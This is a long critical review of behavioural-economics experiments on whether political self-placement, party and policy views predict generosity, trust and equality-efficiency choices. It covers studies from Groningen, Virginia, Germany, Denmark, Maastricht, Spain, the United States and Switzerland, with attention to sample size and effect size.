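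In Groningen, 43% of participants studied economics and another 46% studied business. Field of study matters a great deal in this kind of game. When Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, gave one of Engelmann and Strobel's games to students in Munich, 66% of economics and business students chose the most efficient of three divisions, compared with 27% of students in other subjects.

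Laméris and colleagues adjusted for whether participants studied economics, but grouped business students with everyone else. Their adjustment therefore mostly compares economics students with business students, two groups that Fehr and colleagues had combined.

Economics students were also unevenly spread, making up about 53% of choosers in the luck sessions and 25% in the earned-money sessions, as calculated from the paper's description of the sample. This was probably due to chance in who signed up for which session. The adjustment corrects for the imbalance only if economics students differ from other students by the same amount on the left, in the centre and on the right. If, say, centrists who study economics especially favour efficiency, having fewer of them in the earned-money sessions could explain some of the centrists' apparent move towards equality.

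Only 44% of the choosers were Dutch. The rest may have learned what "left" and "right" mean in countries where the words have different associations, so a score of 3 may not have meant the same thing to everyone. This would tend to weaken any link between self-placement and choice. The mix of nationalities would also make the sample a poor guide to Dutch voters, as would the average age of 20.

The earlier experiment by Fehr and colleagues is a useful comparison for the luck sessions. They ran the game with 220 people in Zurich, including 62 bank and finance employees who hadn't been to college. Participants hadn't earned the money. One person chose whether the other two would receive 21 and 3, 17 and 4, or 13 and 5, and was paid 9 in every case. Afterwards, participants placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10.

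In Fehr and colleagues' study, participants' ideology scores correlated strongly with their votes (0.78) but had virtually no relationship with their choices. For each point further right on the ideology scale, people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal division, with a standard error of 1.7. Someone at 8 was therefore an estimated 9 percentage points less likely to choose it than someone at 2, with a 95% interval from 29 points less likely to 11 points more likely. These results rule out a very large effect of ideology on choices about unearned money, but not a moderate one. The lack of a reliable effect in the Groningen luck sessions is consistent with this.

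### What earning the money changes

Entitlement plausibly determines whether ideology predicts choices. If left and right disagree about whether people deserve what they have, the disagreement should matter more when someone has worked for the money. *Commitment to Political Ideology is a Luxury Only Students Can Afford* (Demel, Barr and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern among students in Spain, but not among employed or unemployed people.

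The Groningen task is not well suited to testing this idea, though, because only the chooser worked. The efficient division gives 18 units to one receiver and 6 to the other, although both watched the same film. Someone who thinks effort should be rewarded has no reason to consider this fair. If anything, he might want more for himself than for either receiver, and neither option in the baseline round offers that.

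Laméris and colleagues could reply that people who earn money feel free to do what they like with it, so their choices show their real preferences. That would explain why right-wingers moved towards efficiency, but left-wingers should then have moved towards equality, and they moved slightly the other way. The researchers also didn't ask choosers whether they felt entitled to the money.

The contest in the earned-money sessions might also have affected choices. Choosers learned whether they were the "high performer" or the "low performer" before dividing any money, and winning or losing may change how people think about inequality, regardless of whether they think they deserve the money. An experiment in which the receivers also worked, and sometimes earned the larger share, would test entitlement better.

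### Why left-wing answers might not predict choices

Laméris and colleagues suggest that left-wingers and centrists behaved similarly either because left-wingers don't act on their stated ideology or because centrists act as if they were left-wing. They favour the second explanation because most people in both groups chose equality. But with earned money, centrists chose equality even more often than left-wingers, so it would be strange to say that centrists were behaving like the left.

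The researchers offer two tentative explanations for why left-wing self-placement had no predictive value. The first is expressive answering. People may call themselves left-wing because they enjoy the label, but take more seriously a choice that decides what three people are paid.

This explanation has two problems. Choosing equality is also free in the baseline round, so a left-winger who enjoys expressing support for it can do so there too. And if left-wing answers were mostly for show, left-wingers should have quickly abandoned equality once it cost them something. Instead, the gap between right-wingers and left-wingers with earned money grew from about 3 points in the baseline round to about 22 when equality became costly, though the samples are too small to settle the matter.

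The second explanation is that people who call themselves left-wing are thinking of something other than economics. This fits better with what Germans said the word brings to mind and with the separate dimension for personal freedom that Laméris and colleagues found among Dutch voters.

Still, the left-wing label does seem to have some economic content. In another part of her doctoral research, Laméris found that left-wing people supported redistribution whether or not they expected their own incomes to rise, while right-wing people supported it less if they expected to move up. The University of Groningen's *A new political divide* (2019) summarises both findings. Perhaps left-wingers favour redistribution by the state but don't see the same issue in the game. If so, the game may be a poorer measure than the label.

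The university's summary also says that "only the right-side of the left-right divide" can explain traditional economic preferences. It omits that the experiment found a reliable effect of right-wing ideology only when people had to earn the money first.

The experiment doesn't appear to have a journal version or a replication. In April 2026, the economics index RePEc listed the paper by Laméris and colleagues only as a July 2018 working paper, in a Munich series and a Brussels series. A replication with several times as many choosers could show whether centrists become more egalitarian when they earn their money. If they don't, little reason remains to treat the two sides of the scale differently.

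## Ideology in trust, public goods and sharing games

Students in Groningen chose between two fixed divisions of money. Most other paid experiments on ideology let people decide how much to give, send or contribute. Some researchers found left-wing participants more generous, some found no difference, and some found a difference only under certain conditions.

### Cooperation and trust

Anderson, Mellor and Milyo (2004), in *Do Liberals Play Nice?*, tested 144 students at the College of William and Mary in Virginia. A third played a public goods game in groups of eight. Each student had ten tokens and could keep a token for $1 or contribute it, which paid 25 cents to every member of the group. The other students played the trust game, half of them as senders. Everyone played 30 rounds, learned after each one what others had done, and received the earnings from one round picked at random.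 Afterwards they rated themselves from 0 (extreme conservative) to 10 (extreme liberal).

Students who rated themselves 6 or higher contributed 2.6 tokens on average, and the rest contributed 2.8. In the trust game, liberals sent $5.14 and others $4.85, and both groups returned about a third of the money they had available. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The same students' ideology scores did predict their policy views, correlating at 0.55 with the number of social programmes on which students thought the government spent too little. The scores therefore reflected something about students' politics, so if they did not predict token contributions, the explanation lies in how wanting more public spending relates to contributing tokens.

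The experiment may have missed a link between ideology and contributions, because its sample of 48 people was very small. Judging by how much contributions varied, liberals and others would have had to differ by about 1.3 tokens, nearly half the average contribution, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Anderson and colleagues also suspected that liberals might behave differently only when they could see inequality, so they varied the fee that students got for showing up. In some rounds everyone received $7.50, while in others one student received $20 and the rest $7 or $4. When fees were unequal, senders who were one standard deviation more liberal sent 5% to 7% more, and responders who were one standard deviation more liberal returned 7% to 8% more. But each of these regressions used 1,440 decisions by only 48 people, and the differences were no longer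 significant when the researchers accounted more cautiously for these repeated decisions. The experiment is better described as inconclusive, although later papers tend to cite it as finding little or no effect of ideology.

A later German experiment with 454 people, many of them psychology students, had a clearer result. People who intended to vote for right-of-centre parties contributed less to a public good and sent less in a trust game than those who intended to vote for left-of-centre parties. Both gaps were about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen left-wing voter would contribute more than a randomly chosen right-wing voter about 60% of the time. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how much they returned in the trust game. Politics was also unrelated to choices between a lottery and a safe payment, so a general dislike of risk is unlikely to explain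 the gaps.

The German researchers think that feedback hid the effect of ideology in Virginia. This is plausible, since someone who sees others keep their tokens for several rounds may stop contributing whatever her politics. In the researchers' own experiment, people played each game once and knew nothing about their partners. However, a much larger Danish experiment also gave people no feedback before they chose, and left-wing and right-wing participants contributed about the same in its standard public goods game.

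### Giving to a pot or taking from it

The Danish experiment mainly tested the effect of how the game was described. In *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) analysed the choices of 1,926 people who took part online in 2008, about 11% of the 18,027 randomly selected adults Statistics Denmark had invited.

Participants played in groups of four. In the "give" version, each person had 50 kroner (about €6.70) and decided how much to put into a common pot. In the "take" version, the 50 kroner started in the pot and each person decided how much to withdraw. Either way, the experimenters doubled whatever ended up in the pot and divided it equally. Leaving 20 kroner in the pot therefore had the same consequences as putting 20 kroner in.

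Fosgaard and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 5 on the World Values Survey question as left and 6 to 10 as right. The two groups contributed similar amounts in the give version, but left-wingers contributed 11% more in the take version. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the gap was about 1 krone in the give version and about 4 kroner in the take version, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The researchers would have concluded that ideology doesn't matter if they had run only the standard give version, and that left-wingers contribute about 2 kroner more if they had combined the two versions.

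Fosgaard and colleagues also tried to explain why the left reacted to the framing. People in the take version expected others to contribute less and so contributed less themselves, but this effect was smaller on the left. People's beliefs about others, their willingness to match others' contributions and their misunderstandings of the game did not explain most of the rest of the left's reaction. The researchers suggest that a shared pot may resemble a government solution, which the left tends to favour, or that taking from others may feel like harming them, but the experiment tested neither idea. They had already used these data in two papers on framing, so a replication with new participants would be valuable.

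### Similar gifts for different reasons

In *Small-World Conservatives and Rigid Liberals*, Thomsson and Vostroknutov (2016; journal version 2017) argue that left and right gave the same amount on average, but for different reasons, in their dictator game at Maastricht University. Most participants were German and Dutch undergraduates, and 143 participants made a decision as dictator. Each divided €10 in 50-cent tokens and could give away at most half.

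In the standard version, receivers knew that the money came from the dictator. In the other version, they knew only that there was a two-thirds chance that it did. In the remaining third of cases, a computer copied a choice from an earlier experiment. Before choosing, dictators learned whether the computer would decide instead, so those who did choose faced the same options as in the standard version. The two versions differed only in how sure receivers could be about who was responsible.

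Participants then did two more paid tasks. In the first, they rated how socially appropriate it was to give each amount, and earned €2 if their rating of a randomly chosen amount matched the most common one in their session. In the second, they put 50 balls into two baskets. Each ball earned 10 cents in the yellow basket and 5 cents in the blue one, but the rule in the instructions was to use the blue basket. Following the rule for every ball cost €2.50. At the end of the session, participants placed themselves on a five-point left-right scale.

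Thomsson and Vostroknutov combined these tasks in a simple model of how satisfied a dictator is with a choice:

U(x) = βx + φg(x)

Here *x* is the amount the dictator keeps, *β* is how much she values money, *g(x)* is how appropriate she thinks it is to keep that amount, and *φ* is how much she cares about following rules. Thomsson and Vostroknutov estimated *φ* from the share of balls in the blue basket. In this model, she gives more if she cares about rules and thinks that giving half is much more appropriate than giving nothing. They multiplied *φ* by this difference in appropriateness, and the result can be called a norm score.

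In the standard version, right-wingers with a norm score of 1 gave an estimated 5.5 tokens, compared with 2.9 for those with a score of 0. The norm score and the version of the game together accounted for 34% of the variation in right-wingers' gifts, but only 1% of the variation in left-wingers'. Right-wingers with a norm score of 0 gave about 1.4 tokens (70 cents) less when the receiver couldn't be sure who was responsible, although this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers conclude that right-wingers follow a social norm and want others to see them do so. They conjecture that left-wingers rely more on general ideas about redistribution.

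A comparison of average giving can miss ideological differences in how people react to a change in the situation. Suppose half of right-wingers give €4 because they care about a norm and the other half give nothing, while every left-winger gives €2. Both groups average €2, but making people less identifiable might change only what the right gives. Self-placement would then predict that reaction, even though it doesn't predict average generosity.

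The Maastricht data only weakly support this account, partly because the averages weren't clearly equal. Across both versions, left-wingers gave an average of €2.05 and right-wingers €1.62 (p = 0.067 for the difference). With 111 people on the left and right combined, this result is too uncertain to show either a difference or the absence of one.

The evidence that the two sides had different motives comes from separate regressions, in which the norm score was significant for the right but not for the left. This doesn't show that its effect differed significantly between them. In the standard version, a one-point higher norm score was associated with 2.6 more tokens among right-wingers (standard error 0.8) and 1.0 more among left-wingers (standard error 1.0). The gap of 1.6 has a standard error of roughly 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger in the uncertain version,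 but the paper doesn't report enough to test it.

Left-wingers also responded to norms when Thomsson and Vostroknutov left out the ball task. In the uncertain version, the left-wingers who saw a bigger difference in appropriateness between giving half and giving nothing gave significantly more. The left may care about sharing norms but see little point in obeying an arbitrary rule about baskets.

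### Students, workers and earned money

The Groningen experiment was a poor test of entitlement because only the choosers worked. In the Spanish experiment described in the working paper *Labor Market Participation, Political Ideology and Distributive Preferences* (2016), Demel and colleagues had everyone work, including the people whose money was at stake. The 412 participants in Bilbao and Córdoba, mostly aged 20 to 35, were 161 employed people, 137 unemployed people and 114 students.

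Participants spent seven minutes sorting coloured gravel. Each then received a tray of 44 €1 counters, divided among four people as €6, €10, €12 and €16. In some sessions these amounts depended on how much gravel each person had sorted, and in others on luck. Participants could move the counters however they liked, including to themselves, and one randomly chosen person's division determined what all four were paid. Afterwards, participants placed themselves on a ten-point left-right scale.

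The researchers measured how closely the money participants gave each person followed that person's starting amount, and how much more closely it did when people had earned those amounts. The table, calculated from the paper's regressions, shows how much more of a €10 gap between two people's starting amounts participants preserved when the gap was earned than when it was due to luck.

| Participants | At 2 on the scale | At 8 on the scale |
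|---|---|---|
| Students | €1.17 | €5.85 |
| Employed | €4.08 | €3.90 |
| Unemployed | €0.15 | €3.21 |

Among students, those on the right respected earnings much more than those on the left, as economists usually assume, and the relationship was statistically significant. Employed people respected earnings about equally across the left-right scale. Demel and colleagues originally argued that labour market realities override ideology, because people with jobs want to keep what they earn and people without jobs see less reason to reward earnings. In the summary of the published version, they describe the findings more cautiously, as associations.

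The title of that version calls commitment to ideology "a luxury only students can afford", a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. The unemployed show a similar pattern to students, though weaker and not statistically significant. For each step to the right, the effect of earning on how closely gifts followed starting amounts changed by 0.078 among students (standard error 0.038), 0.051 among the unemployed (0.042) and −0.003 among the employed (0.048). The difference between students and the employed is 0.081, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the experiment doesn't reliably show that ideology matters more for students. The researchers' own test found that they could analyse students and employed people as one group.

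Students were also about six years younger than the others, so age, work experience and many other things could explain the difference between the groups, if it is real. A study that followed the same people from university into work would be more informative.

### What might explain the conflicting results

The table below compares the five experiments. For Maastricht and Spain it counts only the choices that the researchers used in their main analysis.

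| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Ideology measure | Left compared with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, public goods | 48 | $10 | Self-rating, 0–10 | 0.2 tokens less, not significant |
| Virginia, trust (senders) | 48 | $10 | Self-rating, 0–10 | $0.29 more, not significant |
| Germany, public goods and trust | 454 | €2 per person | Intended vote, self-placement and policy views | About a third of a standard deviation more |
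| Denmark, public goods | 1,926 | 50 kroner | Self-placement, 1–10 | Similar when giving, 11% more when taking |
| Maastricht, dictator | 143 | €10 | Self-placement, five options | €0.43 more, p = 0.067 |
| Spain, four-person division | 364 | €44 for the group | Self-placement, 1–10 | Less regard for earnings, significant only among students |

Chance probably explains much of the conflict between these results. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality in six common economic games, and found that the traits' average correlations with prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. There is little reason to expect a political label to predict behaviour much better than a personality trait does. Researchers need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. The German, Danish and Spanish experiments had that many, but the Spanish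 result for students comes from only 99 people. The experiments in Virginia and Maastricht could easily have missed a real effect of this size, and any significant result in a small subgroup is likely to overestimate the effect.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Germany and Denmark, though a third large study suggests that the German estimate may be too high. The Max Planck Society's *Does Leaning Left Politically Make You a More Prosocial Person?* describes research on about 1,800 Germans who answered questions about their politics and personality and played several games. According to PsyPost's *Are left-wing people more altruistic?*, people on the left scored somewhat higher on prosocial traits, but political orientation had only weak or negligible correlations with behaviour in the dictator and public goods games. It was meaningfully linked to behaviour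 only in the Social Value Orientation task, in which people choose between fixed ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. This task is also the most similar of the three to the distribution choices in Groningen.

Whether a survey asks about parties or about left and right doesn't seem to matter much. In the German experiment with 454 people, self-placement predicted contributions about as well as a score based on 38 policy statements. Each explained about 2 percentage points more of the variation than personality and demographics alone. In Virginia, neither party nor ideology predicted contributions. Fosgaard and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian students in which those who voted for left-wing parties gave about 10% more in a dictator game. The study's focus on votes is unlikely to explain its positive result.

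Separating students from other adults doesn't explain the different results either, since the Virginia and German samples both consisted largely of students. National differences are harder to rule out, because "liberal" and "left" aren't the same label and the only American experiment here is too small to show whether Americans behave differently from Europeans.

Framing is the explanation with the best direct evidence, because Fosgaard and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two versions. But the German experiment used the standard give version and still found a difference, so framing can't explain why its result conflicts with the Danish one.

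The relationship between ideology and behaviour may also depend on who pays. In Spain, ideology was unrelated to how much people kept for themselves, but among students it was related to how they divided money among the others. Left and right may disagree more about what is fair between other people than about how much of their own money to give up. If so, the dictator and public goods games are poor tests of ideology, since both mainly measure how much people give up. However, left-wingers did give up more of their own money in the Danish take version, which is evidence against this explanation. None of the five experiments varied who paid while keeping everything else the same.

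Research on charitable donations, which always cost the giver money, is no more settled. The 2021 meta-analysis *Are conservatives more charitable than liberals in the U.S.?* combined 421 estimates from 31 studies after earlier work had produced mixed results. Thomsson and Vostroknutov cite a book by Arthur Brooks, which found that American conservatives donate more than liberals and attributed this to deeper characteristics such as religion and family values. Someone who gives to a church every week may still keep the whole €10 in a laboratory, where the receiver is an anonymous student who had an equal chance of being the one to decide.

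## Paid choices in large population samples

Some researchers have added paid choices to large surveys that also ask about politics, to detect links between ideology and choices that small student experiments can miss. With a thousand or more participants, they can estimate the size of even a weak link fairly well.

These studies compare people's paid choices with three survey measures of their politics: self-placement, attitudes to particular policies, and the party or candidate they say they support. These measures are related but far from interchangeable. In the German panel described next, self-placement correlated at 0.52 with the party people said they had voted for.

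### Sorting Germans by what they would pay

Kerschbamer and Müller (2020), in *Social preferences and political attitudes*, used the German Internet Panel, which recruits a random sample of 16- to 75-year-olds face to face and gives tablets to those without internet access. In May 2016, 2,794 members completed six lists of choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous recipient.

In every row of every list, the left-hand option gave both people €10. The right-hand option gave the recipient a fixed amount and the participant an amount that rose from row to row. Participants marked the first row in which they preferred the right-hand option.

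In the list where the recipient gets €5 on the right, someone who cares only about her own money switches once the right-hand option pays her about €10. If she still prefers the equal division when she could have €10.50, she gives up 50 cents so that the recipient gets €5 more. If she has already switched at €9.50, she pays 50 cents to make the recipient €5 worse off.

In another list, the right-hand option pays the recipient €15, which is more than the participant gets. When that option pays her €10.50, choosing the equal division instead costs her 50 cents and the recipient €5. When it pays her €9.50, choosing it over the equal division costs her 50 cents and gains the recipient €5.

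People can help, harm or ignore the recipient when they are ahead, and can do any of the three when they are behind, which makes nine distributional types. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 11 (right) in a survey about six months earlier.

| Type | When ahead | When behind | Share of sample | Average self-placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Ignores | Ignores | 5.0% | 6.19 |
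| Maximin | Helps | Ignores | 7.9% | 5.65 |
| Spiteful | Harms | Harms | 9.0% | 5.56 |
| Inequality-averse | Helps | Harms | 64.8% | 5.46 |
| Envious | Ignores | Harms | 3.5% | 5.39 |
| Altruistic | Helps | Helps | 3.8% | 5.33 |
| Three rarer types | Mixed | Mixed | 6.0% | 5.67 |

The selfish group is small because people count as selfish only if they won't give up even 20 cents to change the recipient's income by a euro. In an ordinary dictator game, giving someone a euro costs a euro, and by that standard at least 52% of the sample would be selfish.

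Each choice also had a small expected cost. Participants knew that the computer would select about 250 of an expected 3,000 people to be paid for one row of one list, and another 250 to be paid as recipients. With 60 rows in total, giving up 50 cents in one row cost less than a tenth of a cent on average.

Kerschbamer and Müller found that selfish people placed themselves furthest right, on average 0.73 points to the right of the inequality-averse. They call selfish people the "extremists" on the right, but the group's average of 6.19 is barely to the right of the scale's midpoint of 6. The averages of all the other types are within about a third of a point of one another.

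The most interesting comparison for the left-right question is between altruistic and inequality-averse people. Both types help someone who has less than they do. When the other person has more, altruists pay to raise the total, while the inequality-averse pay to keep things equal. This is close to the equality-efficiency choice in Groningen, and the left should favour equality. Yet the two types placed themselves almost identically on the left-right scale, with altruists slightly further left. There were only about 100 altruists, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. But in this sample, self-placement seems more closely related to whether people care about someone else's income at all than to how they weigh equality against the total.

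Oddly, spiteful and envious people also placed themselves to the left of selfish people. Careless clicking may explain part of this. It can make someone look spiteful, whereas participants count as selfish only if they switch at around €10 in list after list, and careless participants would probably place themselves, on average, close to everyone else. But carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap between the spiteful and the selfish was just as large among the 1,734 people whose choices were fully consistent across lists.

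The types also predicted votes and policy attitudes. Kerschbamer and Müller ranked eight parties from left to right. They built an index of attitudes to redistribution from four questions on taxes, income differences, pensions and unemployment, and an index of attitudes to immigration from four questions about refugees.

| Political answer | Inequality-averse compared with selfish | Variation explained by all the types |
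|---|---|---|
| Self-placement | 0.73 points further left | 0.9% |
| Party voted for | 0.94 places further left | 1.6% |
| Party they would vote for now | 0.93 places further left | 1.5% |
| Redistribution | 0.49 standard deviations more supportive | 1.7% |
| Immigration | 0.20 standard deviations more favourable | 4.1% |

### A reliable difference that predicts little

Kerschbamer and Müller describe the relation between choices and politics as "strong and robust", and it is certainly robust. The 0.73-point gap in self-placement is more than four times its standard error of 0.17. The gap stayed between 0.68 and 0.76 when they defined the types differently and when they excluded inconsistent participants by either of two rules.

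But the relation is not strong. The types explained only 0.9% of the variation in self-placement, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. The share of variation explained, R², compares how much people differ within types with how much they differ overall:

R² = 1 − (variance within types ÷ total variance)

The published figures imply that self-placements had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is the typical error from guessing the overall average for every participant. Guessing the average for each participant's type instead would reduce that error by only half a percent. In a random pair of one selfish and one inequality-averse person, the selfish one would be further right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

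A result can be both robust and a poor guide to individuals because the standard error depends on the number of people and R² doesn't. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, with a standard deviation of s within each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly:

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Four times as many participants would halve the standard error of the difference, but people of the same type would still disagree about politics as much as before.

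R² is also low because selfish people are rare. If half the sample were selfish and the gap stayed the same, R² would rise to about 4%. The gap is therefore more useful for comparing groups. R² is more useful for judging whether a participant's self-placement can serve as a proxy for how he would divide money, and with an R² this low, it would probably be a very poor one.

In the paper, adding age, income, education and other characteristics raised R² to 4.7%, but most of this reflects those characteristics rather than the types. Without those characteristics, replacing the types with scores for how much people would pay to help or harm, and the squares of those scores, raised R² from 0.9% to 2.3%. Sorting people into types therefore loses some information, as does noise in the answers, but the link remains weak.

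### Separating selfishness from a taste for efficiency

Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, varied the price of giving in a dictator game, so the total payout was not fixed. Their 1,002 participants came from the American Life Panel, an online survey of adults across the United States. Each participant made 50 choices, and the computer paid out one of those choices at 50 cents per token.

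Participants clicked on a point along a sloping line on the screen. Each point was a combination of tokens for themselves and tokens for another American. On one line, a participant might keep up to 100 tokens or give up to 50, so she gave up two tokens for each one the other person received. On another, she might keep up to 50 or give up to 100, so the other person received two tokens for each one she gave up.

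To summarise each person's 50 choices, Fisman and colleagues estimated a utility function, a formula for how satisfied the person is with a division:

U = [α·s^ρ + (1 − α)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *s* is the number of tokens the participant keeps and *o* is the number the other person gets. The parameter *α* is the weight she puts on her own payoff. At 0.5 she values both people equally, and at 1 she is completely selfish. The parameter *ρ* describes how she weighs equality against the total payoff. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because a 1% change in the price of giving always changes the ratio of *s* to *o* by the same percentage.

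The table shows what someone who values both people equally (*α* = 0.5) would choose on the two example lines.

| *ρ* | Giving is expensive: keeps / gives | Giving is cheap: keeps / gives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 67 / 17 | 17 / 67 |
| 0 | 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 |
| −1 | 41 / 29 | 29 / 41 |
| Extremely negative | 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 |

Someone with a *ρ* close to 1 wants the largest total and doesn't mind who gets it. She looks selfish when giving is expensive and generous when it is cheap, which distinguishes her from a selfish person, who keeps everything in both cases. Fisman and colleagues call people with a *ρ* above 0 efficiency-focused and those below 0 equality-focused. About 58% of participants were equality-focused. About 31% valued both people roughly equally, and 16% were selfish.

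Only *ρ* predicted voting. Among the 766 people who said they had voted for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, efficiency-focused people were 6.8 percentage points less likely than equality-focused people to have chosen Obama, the candidate more in favour of redistribution. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 13 points. Efficiency-focused people were also 10.4 points less likely to identify as Democrats rather than Republicans.

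The result for voting depends on comparing people of similar race, income, age and so on who live in the same state. With adjustments for demographics but not state, the gap was 4.5 points and not statistically significant. With no adjustments, there was no significant link. Fisman and colleagues explain that black and low-income Americans tended to support Obama but were more focused on efficiency in the experiment, which hid the link in the full sample.

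Adjusting for these characteristics makes sense when trying to isolate one motive for voting among many, but it doesn't show that Obama voters as a group chose equality more often than Romney voters. The study offers little support for using reported vote on its own as an indicator of a preference for equality.

Selfishness (*α*) didn't predict voting or party identification, even after all the adjustments. A completely selfish person was an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to have voted for Obama than someone who valued both people equally, with an interval from 5 points less likely to 12 points more likely. In Germany, by contrast, selfishness was the preference that mattered. Kerschbamer and Müller point out that people in the American experiment couldn't pay to make someone else worse off, so its design couldn't separate selfish people from spiteful and envious ones. That may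 have hidden a difference. The countries and party systems also differ, and the American results concern votes and party identification, not self-placement.

### Generosity in four countries

Dawes, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Generosity and Political Preferences*, ran a standard dictator game with more than 5,000 people in Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first three samples came from large national online surveys, while the American one consisted of 262 university students. Participants divided about $100 to $160, but the researchers paid only a few of them, chosen at random, so average earnings ranged from 7 cents in Canada to $1.40 in Sweden. Dawes and colleagues note that stakes made relatively little difference in earlier research on this game.

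People further to the right gave less in all three countries where the survey asked for self-placement. Gifts fell by 0.9% of the money in Sweden, 0.5% in the UK and 1.5% in the United States for each point to the right on a ten- or eleven-point scale. Swedes at 10 therefore gave less than Swedes at 1, by about 8% of the money. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but its table clearly shows that people further right gave less.) The British result was only marginally significant and shrank after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. Judging by the standard errors, self-placement explained roughly 2% of the variation in gifts in Sweden and the United States, and about 0.2% in the UK.

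Policy attitudes also predicted giving. In Canada, people gave about 4% more of the money for each additional C$1,000 a year they said they would pay in tax to shorten medical waiting lists. The American students' answers to the World Values Survey question about whether incomes should be more equal, which Rockey compared with self-placement, predicted their gifts about as well as self-placement did.

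In Sweden, left-right self-placement predicted behaviour better than a question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. A narrower economic question is therefore not always a better predictor than a broad label. However, the Swedish self-placement question may have had an advantage because it told people which parties counted as left and right.

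The pattern for party identification was less consistent. Supporters of Sweden's right-wing parties gave 4.6% less of the money than supporters of the left, and Canadian Conservatives gave 2.9% less than supporters of the left-wing New Democrats. The difference in the US was too uncertain to interpret. In the UK, Labour supporters were keener on public spending, but Conservatives gave slightly more, although the difference was not significant.

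Dawes and colleagues also asked people how much they would give to someone whose politics they knew. Left-wing Swedes gave 15% more of the money to a left-wing recipient than to a right-wing one, while right-wing Swedes favoured their own side by 6%. Left-wing Swedes gave more to their own side than right-wing Swedes gave to theirs, but less to their opponents. If people in an anonymous game imagine a recipient much like themselves, some of the left's apparent generosity could be loyalty to its own side, but the experiment can't show whom they imagined.

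### Swiss proposals to redistribute income

In most countries, people vote for parties that combine economic policies with many others. The Swiss vote several times a year on single proposals, which lets researchers ask about redistribution separately. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2022), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, surveyed 815 Swiss citizens in 2017 about four proposals:

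- higher minimum tax rates on large incomes and fortunes
- a rule that no company may pay anyone more than 20 times its lowest wage
- a national minimum wage
- an unconditional basic income

Two of the four proposals were identical to ones from recent national votes, and the other two were similar. The researchers asked people whether they would support each proposal if the vote were "this weekend", so the answers record stated support rather than actual votes.

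Participants also made 14 paid choices between different ways of dividing money with another person. In some, they could give up money to help the other person. In others, equality required both people to accept less. Fehr and colleagues then used an algorithm that groups people with similar choices without fixing the number of groups in advance. It found three:

- **Inequality-averse (51%):** mostly chose equal pay, even when it left both people with less.
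- **Altruistic (34%):** gave up money for someone worse off, but wouldn't reduce anyone's pay for the sake of equality.
- **Predominantly selfish (15%):** mostly took the most money for themselves.

Inequality-averse people supported the four proposals more than selfish people did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap between altruists and selfish people was slightly smaller. Both gaps came almost entirely from people with above-median incomes, among whom they were 57% of a standard deviation for the inequality-averse and 43% for altruists. Among people with lower incomes, the three groups gave similar answers.

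Fehr and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the government taxes all incomes at one rate, loses some of the revenue in the process and shares out the rest equally. A selfish person with income *y* in a country with average income *ȳ* wants a tax rate of:

1 − *y*/*ȳ*

In the model, a self-interested person who earns half the average wants a tax rate of 50%, and one who earns the average or more wants no tax. A poor person can therefore support redistribution without caring about anyone else, but a rich person who supports it probably has another motive. For example, someone who earns 20% more than the average but strongly dislikes inequality might want a rate of around 20%.

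This makes it harder to treat political answers as a sign of generosity, since people can give the same answer out of self-interest or concern for others. Fisman and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the United States, where selfish people should lean towards the Democrats if they are poor and the Republicans if they are rich. They didn't find one, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

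The Swiss researchers checked their measure of support in two ways. First, they compared average support for the two identical proposals in each canton (Switzerland's regions) with the share of voters there who had approved them. The correlation of 0.61 is encouraging, but it compares cantons rather than individuals, and the survey had only about 34 participants per canton. People may also overstate their support. Early polls before the original four votes put average support at 41.5%, but only 31% of voters eventually approved.

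In the second check, a paid choice two years later, 573 of the participants received 20 Swiss francs and could donate some of it to civic groups that supported or opposed redistribution. People who had backed all four proposals gave 0.48 standard deviations more to the supporting groups than people who had answered "don't know" to all four. Stated support explained 7.8% of the variation in these donations. It also predicted smaller donations to the opposing groups, but explained only 1.3% of the variation in those.

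The 7.8% is several times higher than any figure for self-placement in these studies, probably because the question and the donation were about the same thing. It is also convincing evidence that people meant their answers, since few would give money away to stay consistent with a survey from two years before. However, donating to a campaign is itself a political act, so while the result shows that people who say they support redistribution will pay something to promote it, it doesn't show that they would share money with a stranger.

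The proposals also separated altruists from inequality-averse people, though in Germany the two groups had placed themselves at nearly the same point on the left-right scale. Inequality-averse people clearly supported the pay cap and the higher taxes, which mainly aim to reduce the incomes of the rich. Altruists supported them only about half as strongly, and their support was not statistically distinguishable from that of selfish people. The left-right scale may be too broad to distinguish wanting to help the poor from wanting the rich to have less.

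### Economic and social issues

If games about money measure economic ideology, they should predict views on redistribution better than views on social and cultural questions. The Swiss evidence supports this. A revised version of *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) adds a proposal unrelated to redistribution. The three groups didn't differ in their support for it, which suggests that the choices weren't just a sign of general political enthusiasm, though one proposal can't represent every issue outside economics.

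The German results show the opposite pattern. The types explained 4.1% of the variation in attitudes to immigration, more than twice as much as for redistribution. Altruists were 0.83 standard deviations more favourable to immigration than the selfish, while the inequality-averse were 0.20 more favourable. Spiteful and envious people had much the same views on immigration as the selfish, but were more supportive of redistribution.

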